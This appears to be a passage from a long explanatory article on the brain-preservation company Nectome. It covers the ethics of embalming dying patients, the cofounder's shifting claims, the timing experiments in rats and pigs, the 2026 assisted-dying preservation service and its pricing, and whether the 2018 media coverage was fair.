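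These arguments are harder to apply to a surgeon who embalms a patient, because fixation rules out biological revival. Good intentions may affect how we judge the surgeon, but they don't improve the patient's chances. Under the ordinary definition of death, killing the patient is part of how the procedure works, so it is hard to describe as a side effect. Under the information-theoretic definition, the patient may still be alive, but only if fixed tissue preserves memories, which neuroscientists dispute.

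Doctors are doubtful too. German and colleagues report that in the 2025 survey of American physicians by Zeleznikow-Johnston's team, the median respondent gave a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions could retain enough information for a future recovery. About 47% found the idea implausible and 28% found it plausible. That is more support than the critics of 2018 might have predicted, but far too little for doctors to treat preservation as an established way of saving lives.

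### False hope and future people

Hendricks accused the industry of selling an "abjectly false hope" and wrote that those who profited from it deserved "our anger and contempt". In his exchange with Hayworth, he clarified that he objected to companies charging money based on technology that does not exist, not to research on preserving tissue. He compared these companies to someone selling tickets to Mars. He added that people making decisions about the end of their lives are easy to exploit. *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, a 2023 legal article, makes the same complaint about cryonics companies and blames a lack of regulation.

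Hayworth agreed with much of this. He thought that nobody should pay $80,000 to have their brain frozen without rigorous evidence that the method at least preserves the connectome, and that only regulated doctors should do it. But he did not think companies should first have to show that they could revive someone, because people who are dying now cannot wait. He compared preservation to storing the DNA of endangered species before anyone knows how to bring a species back. The comparison is reasonable for research and donated brains, but less persuasive for a paid service, which sells customers the hope of being revived.

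The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more suspicious of the business model. In *Time traveling refugees* (2018), he observed that it was convenient for a company if every customer who had paid for a future service was dead and could not complain. One early cryonics business had let eleven bodies decompose. Published quality checks like those Hayworth proposed would let a family find out whether the brain had been well preserved, but they could not guarantee that the company would survive for a century.

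Brooks also doubted that anyone would bother to revive the customers. Scientists spent years studying Ötzi, who had lain frozen in the Alps for over 5,000 years. Brooks was sure that they would have revived him if they could, but did not think they would have revived 10,000 such bodies. Even if future societies are much richer, they might not be willing to help, since today's rich countries are much richer than Elizabethan England was and often turn refugees away.

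Hendricks told MIT Technology Review that "burdening future generations with our brain banks is just comically arrogant." In reply, Cerullo argues that society could wait to revive people until it could afford to, and that simulated people would need little space or energy because their computers could run underground in a desert on cheap solar power. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* adds that preserved people would bring diversity and wisdom to the societies that revived them.

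Cerullo's reply is the stronger one. If future people are free to leave the brains in storage, the burden on them is small, though somebody would still have to keep the brains cold. But that freedom also leaves customers with little assurance of ever waking up.

Cerullo accepts that revival might never happen, but says the customer would then be no worse off than without preservation. Apart from the money, this is roughly true for someone who has already died. It would not have been true for any Nectome patient who died earlier than they otherwise would have, because they would have lost the rest of their life.

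## How did Nectome's cofounder respond, and what did the company do next?

In the weeks after the article appeared, Song played down what she had told Regalado. Over the next eight years she replaced the plan to embalm living patients with a procedure that starts minutes after death. Nectome began taking advance payments for it in March 2026.

### The denials of April 2018

MIT ended the contract, citing the company's scientific premises and public statements, and Song and McCanna replied on Nectome's website. As Quartz reported, they wrote that human brain preservation could benefit humanity only if its developers worked "in the light" and took advice from doctors and neuroscientists. They also said that "rushing to apply vitrification today would be extremely irresponsible" and would put people off a properly tested method later.

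The founders also toned down the rest of the site. Live Science noticed that Nectome had removed the line about backing up people's minds and now called its research a "promising first step".

On 3 April Song emailed Live Science to complain about its earlier article, which had said the company wanted to flood the arteries of living, terminally ill people with embalming fluid. She thought this gave readers the impression that Nectome was already doing so, when it was only working on donated bodies. The company had not done it, she wrote, "nor do we plan to administer embalming fluids on a living animal or human".

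Some of this is consistent with Regalado's article. Nectome had never treated a living person. Song may have used "plan" to mean a procedure with a specific patient and date. The founders may also have dropped the idea during three weeks of bad publicity.

But the email can't accurately describe what Song wanted in March. She had told Regalado that the company hoped to try its method soon on someone planning an assisted death, and the plan was to start pumping while that person was still alive. In the parts of the email that Live Science published, Song did not say that Regalado had misquoted her, and the Brain Preservation Foundation had described the same plan. Song later recalled that she had once thought a human brain might stay preservable for two hours after death. If she already thought so in April 2018, she could have been planning by then to wait until patients had died, but that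 would have been a change of plan.

Her denial about animals is also doubtful. Hayworth watched a live rabbit being embalmed in 2015, although Song was at 21st Century Medicine then. In 2026, the commenter answering questions for Nectome under *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* said that with animals the company can give a euthanasia drug, wait for unconsciousness and connect the pumps before death.

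Song conceded more on the science, including Gershman's main point. She told Live Science that although Nectome was named after the connectome, she did not think electron microscope images would be enough to reconstruct consciousness "or even memories". She called the connectome a "vital first step".

Song conceded less to MIT, which had said that nobody knew how to determine what a simulated brain would feel. She replied that neuroscience had always advanced partly by disruptive leaps and that finding out was "an achievable goal", though Nectome could not yet promise to reach it. She did not explain how it could be done. She said the federal grant was "in transition" and that she hoped MIT would work with the company again.

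### A narrower goal

Song then avoided reporters for most of a year. When she spoke to Begley, a science writer at the medical news site STAT, for an article published in January 2019, she described nearly everything about the company more modestly. Thirty people had now paid $10,000 each, and Song called them "early supporters" of her research. She said Nectome had not promised or even offered them anything. The company had not offered them uploading, but in 2018 it had offered them first access to any later service. Song had described the Portland case to Regalado as a trial run for such a service, but she now called it early research to improve brain banking.

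Song also narrowed Nectome's goal to preserving long-term memory, "not reading or decoding it". She expected neuroscientists to be able to read memories within 100 years, but she repeatedly told Begley that a digital copy of a mind was not coming soon. Begley found it hard to believe that Song would settle for preservation alone. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, thought there was "a decent chance" that a technique like hers could preserve most of what matters for memory, but he doubted that anyone could then work out what the memories were.

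Song had started an experiment to test the narrower claim. In a two-room office near San Francisco's airport, she was training *C. elegans*, the same roundworm that Hendricks studies. The worms reverse when someone taps their plate. After one tap a minute for 20 minutes, an hour's break and another round of taps, they stop reversing because they have learned that the tap is harmless. Song wanted to label the molecules that change at the worms' synapses as they learn, then fix the worms in glutaraldehyde and check whether the changes were still there.

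This was a sensible way to address the objection that fixation might lose the molecules a memory depends on. A positive result would have shown that one simple memory leaves a trace that survives embalming. It would not have shown that anyone could read the trace, or that human memories work the same way. Song cautioned that success in worms would not "show everything works". Her March 2026 posts about the evidence for her method don't mention the worms.

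Nectome also recruited Anders Sandberg, the Oxford philosopher who had co-written the defense of "cryothanasia", to assemble an ethical advisory board. He was to identify problems such as how to get informed consent from future customers and what to do if a government demanded access to someone's preserved memories. The founders had been urged to consult ethicists before the controversy, so this was a real change. Still, they chose someone who had already publicly supported ending a patient's life in order to preserve them.

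Song soon went beyond the narrower message. In a later interview for Digital Trends' *Meet the man on a controversial mission*, she argued that a digital copy of a brain continues the person's life in a sense, because every choice the person made helped shape the copied brain. She predicted that uploading would change society as profoundly as writing did.

### Twelve minutes

During the Covid pandemic, Nectome shrank to Song alone, according to Harms. McCanna left for other technology companies. Song moved to Oregon, where she kept practicing on pigs and on donated human bodies with a couple of assistants.

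Song at first hoped for a two-hour window after death, which would have let her work with hospices across the country and start the procedure after patients had died naturally. One of the cases that ended this hope involved a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who had an assisted death and donated his body to research. Song began pumping in the chemicals about 90 minutes after he died. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, she calls the result the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but the chemicals never reached some regions. Where they did, the tissue around the capillaries had swollen and the fine structure between the cells was indistinct. "Looking at the degree of damage scares me," Song wrote. Hayworth looked at the images and did not think the brain was traceable.

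Song then used rats to test how long the pumping could be delayed. She concluded that it has to start within 12 minutes of death and that the animal needs a blood thinner beforehand. In 2021, preserving a pig took her and two assistants 22 minutes, Harms reports. She has since done the surgery in four and a half minutes.

Song had a strong incentive to find that the new method worked, so she let Andrew Critch test it. Critch is a cofounder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for projects that might help humanity survive in the long term. He watched her give a rat a blood thinner, simulate an assisted death, and wait five minutes after its heart stopped, about as long as surgery on a larger animal would take. The rest of the procedure took nine hours. Song cut the brain in two, kept one half at -32°C, and left the other in an oven at 60°C for about twelve hours. Critch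 used a random number generator to pick four slices from each half, had a laboratory at Berkeley image them, and consulted several neuroscientists. He judged both halves traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment, which Nectome received.

Because Critch chose the slices and took them to the laboratory himself, Song could not have shown him only the best tissue. But this was one rat, and a rat's brain is far smaller than a human's. Song estimates that the time in the oven was equivalent to at least a week at room temperature, which is shorter than the "months" she promises customers in *Less Dead*.

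### The pig experiments

In early March 2026 Song and her colleagues released a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on the same procedure in pigs. They chose pigs because the animals' brains and blood vessels resemble ours. In the abstract, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, they say the method produces "connectomically traceable whole brains". They also put the limit for pigs at about 14 minutes from when the heart stops to when the team starts washing out the blood.

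The evidence for that limit comes from very few animals. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, give the timings that Song's team relied on:

| Time from cardiac arrest | Number of pigs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 minutes | 1 | Fine structure preserved |
| 18.3 minutes | 1 | Preservation failed |
| 22.8 minutes | 1 | Preservation failed |

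These results are consistent with a limit anywhere between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes. Song's team chose the cautious end of that range, which is sensible when planning for patients, but three animals are too few to show how much the limit varies between individuals.

A reader commenting on Song's announcement said the paper described five pigs, with failures in the first two and successes in the other three. The reader called it a cool proof of concept but thought the company had significantly overclaimed, given the tiny sample, the lack of published quantitative data and the obvious conflict of interest. The reader also blamed the two failures on misplaced tubes, whereas Kalfus and colleagues report that Song's team blamed the delay. Both could be true, since a misplaced tube takes time to correct. But if the tubes were part of the problem, the failures are weaker evidence of how long a team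 can safely wait.

The successful brains look good. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) describes intact mitochondria, well-preserved cell membranes and clearly defined synapses, and says the researchers could follow the branches of neurons through three-dimensional images. They also examined larger areas under an ordinary light microscope, which can't show individual connections but can show whether the chemicals reached the tissue, because a badly preserved brain has large white gaps. As with the prize-winning pig of 2018, nobody imaged a whole brain in enough detail to trace it. In her post, Song says more cautiously that the results "appear traceable".

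It is uncertain how well the 14-minute limit applies to people. Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid flows through the brain after its blood supply has stopped. They found that flow gets worse with time, but with no consistent sharp cutoff. In some studies, often with the help of cooling or drugs that raise blood pressure, researchers got fluid through at least part of the brain after 30 or even 60 minutes. Only three of the 192 sets of results came from humans. Two of the four people who wrote the review, including Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, work with the company, but to their credit they did not present its limit as settled. Reaching only part of the brain would not be good enough for Nectome, and Song has good reason to aim for a short delay even if there is no exact deadline.

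### What Nectome offers now

Song announced the new service in *Less Dead* about a week after releasing the preprint. Nectome will only preserve people who schedule their deaths in advance, because no emergency team could reliably arrive in time. Harms, who spent a day with the staff in March 2026, describes how they expect it to work:

1. The client travels to Oregon, where two doctors must agree that they have less than six months to live. The client makes the requests that the state's assisted dying law requires and, after a waiting period, gets a prescription.
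2. The client and their family spend up to two nights at a house that Nectome has converted. In something like a living room, the client mixes the drug and drinks it.
3. A nurse from the client's own medical team monitors the heartbeat and eventually declares death. Harms imagines this taking about 50 minutes.
4. Nectome's team moves the body to an operating room next door, connects tubes to the arteries at the heart, washes out the blood and pumps in fixative, followed by antifreeze.
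5. The family can hold an open-casket funeral. Nectome then stores the whole body at about -32°C, which is much warmer than the -135°C of the original method and within reach of an industrial freezer.

Because the team waits for the declaration of death, the embalming would no longer kill the patient. But Song's findings about timing mean that a terminally ill person who wants to be preserved to Nectome's standard must choose assisted dying instead of waiting for a natural death. Linnarsson's worry that the offer might lead people to end their lives therefore still applies. Ethicists have also warned about problems with consent when a company combines assisted dying with a commercial service, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026).

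The waiting also creates a technical problem. Nectome's pigs were young and healthy and, as Harms understands it, did not die from swallowed drugs. A client will be old or seriously ill, may have hardened arteries, and may take hours to die while breathing weakly. The brain could be short of oxygen well before the heart stops and the 12 minutes begin. When Harms asked Song about this, she did not seem to have a good answer. He gave a 45% chance that full perfusion would prove impossible in at least a quarter of cases, and thought it likely that Nectome would lose significant parts of many early clients' brains while it learned.

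The list price for preservation is $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, customers could pay $100,000 in advance, or buy a $20,000 card that took 10% off the price immediately and another 9% of the price for each year they waited, making preservation free after ten years. They could give away or resell either one. Harms bought two of the cards. He also learned that Nectome's first sale was for a pet dog, which the team was preparing to preserve when he visited.

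Nectome opened sales based on a preprint, although Hayworth had asked in 2018 for a journal article first. Song says she hopes to get accreditation from his foundation and start preserving people in 2026, and that she has asked him to be heavily involved in certifying the company's work.

Nectome has also planned for its own failure, one of Brooks's concerns. It intends to hand preserved bodies to a separate non-profit, with an endowment of about 100 times the annual cost of storing each one. In March 2026 neither the non-profit nor the endowment existed, and the company was still looking for a house to convert. Harms estimated Nectome had begun the year with about $750,000 in the bank and was spending at least $1 million a year. He suspected it had started selling early because it was struggling to find investors.

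In May, Hoodline reported that Nectome would invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months, and that the volunteers would have to donate their bodies for research. Harms describes donation for experiments as a possible option for people who can't afford the service, so the first volunteers may not be paying clients. As of early December 2026, Nectome does not appear to have announced preserving anyone with the new procedure.

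### Was the headline fair?

Harms thinks the March 2018 headline was wrong. In his view, Nectome was a company that would help people who were already dying to preserve as much of themselves as possible, in case somebody could use the information later. He says it was not pitching a mind-uploading service, or one that was "100 percent fatal", "regardless of what Song said in 2018". He accuses the media of focusing on weirdness and controversy and of quoting critics who did not engage with the central idea.

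He is partly right about the uploading, since Nectome proposed to leave that to somebody else. But a reporter could reasonably read the company's old slogan about backing up your mind as a pitch for uploading.

Harms is less convincing about "100 percent fatal", which was Song's own phrase and accurately described the 2018 plan. His objection fits the 2026 service much better, since the client will have died before Nectome's team touches them. Not everyone read Regalado's article as an attack, either, and Live Science called it "favorable".

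Harms also blames Nectome for how it presented itself. He thinks it should have stayed neutral about why someone might want to be preserved, perhaps by pointing out how much we learn from mummies, and should have made much clearer that it was trying to extend lives. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the brain emulation group Carboncopies, admired the research but made a similar criticism. He told Digital Trends that the founders had lacked experience in explaining their plans, and that scientists should not mix up their results with speculation about future medical procedures.

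Song has followed some of this advice. She now says that Nectome is "agnostic" about whether future people will revive its clients by uploading them or by repairing their bodies, and she presents preservation as part of ordinary end-of-life care. But her scientific claims have become bolder. In 2018 she wrote that images of the connectome would not be enough to reconstruct a memory. In *Less Dead* she tells customers that Nectome has evidence that it preserves "all the information that would be needed for revival". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the later one covers the proteins, fats and genetic material in the tissue as well as the wiring. However, the pig experiments only tested whether the brain's structure survived, not whether any memories did.

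In 2026, Harms found that nobody on Nectome's staff had a background in marketing, media relations or law. After the 2018 controversy, he had expected the company to hire a communications team before it started selling.
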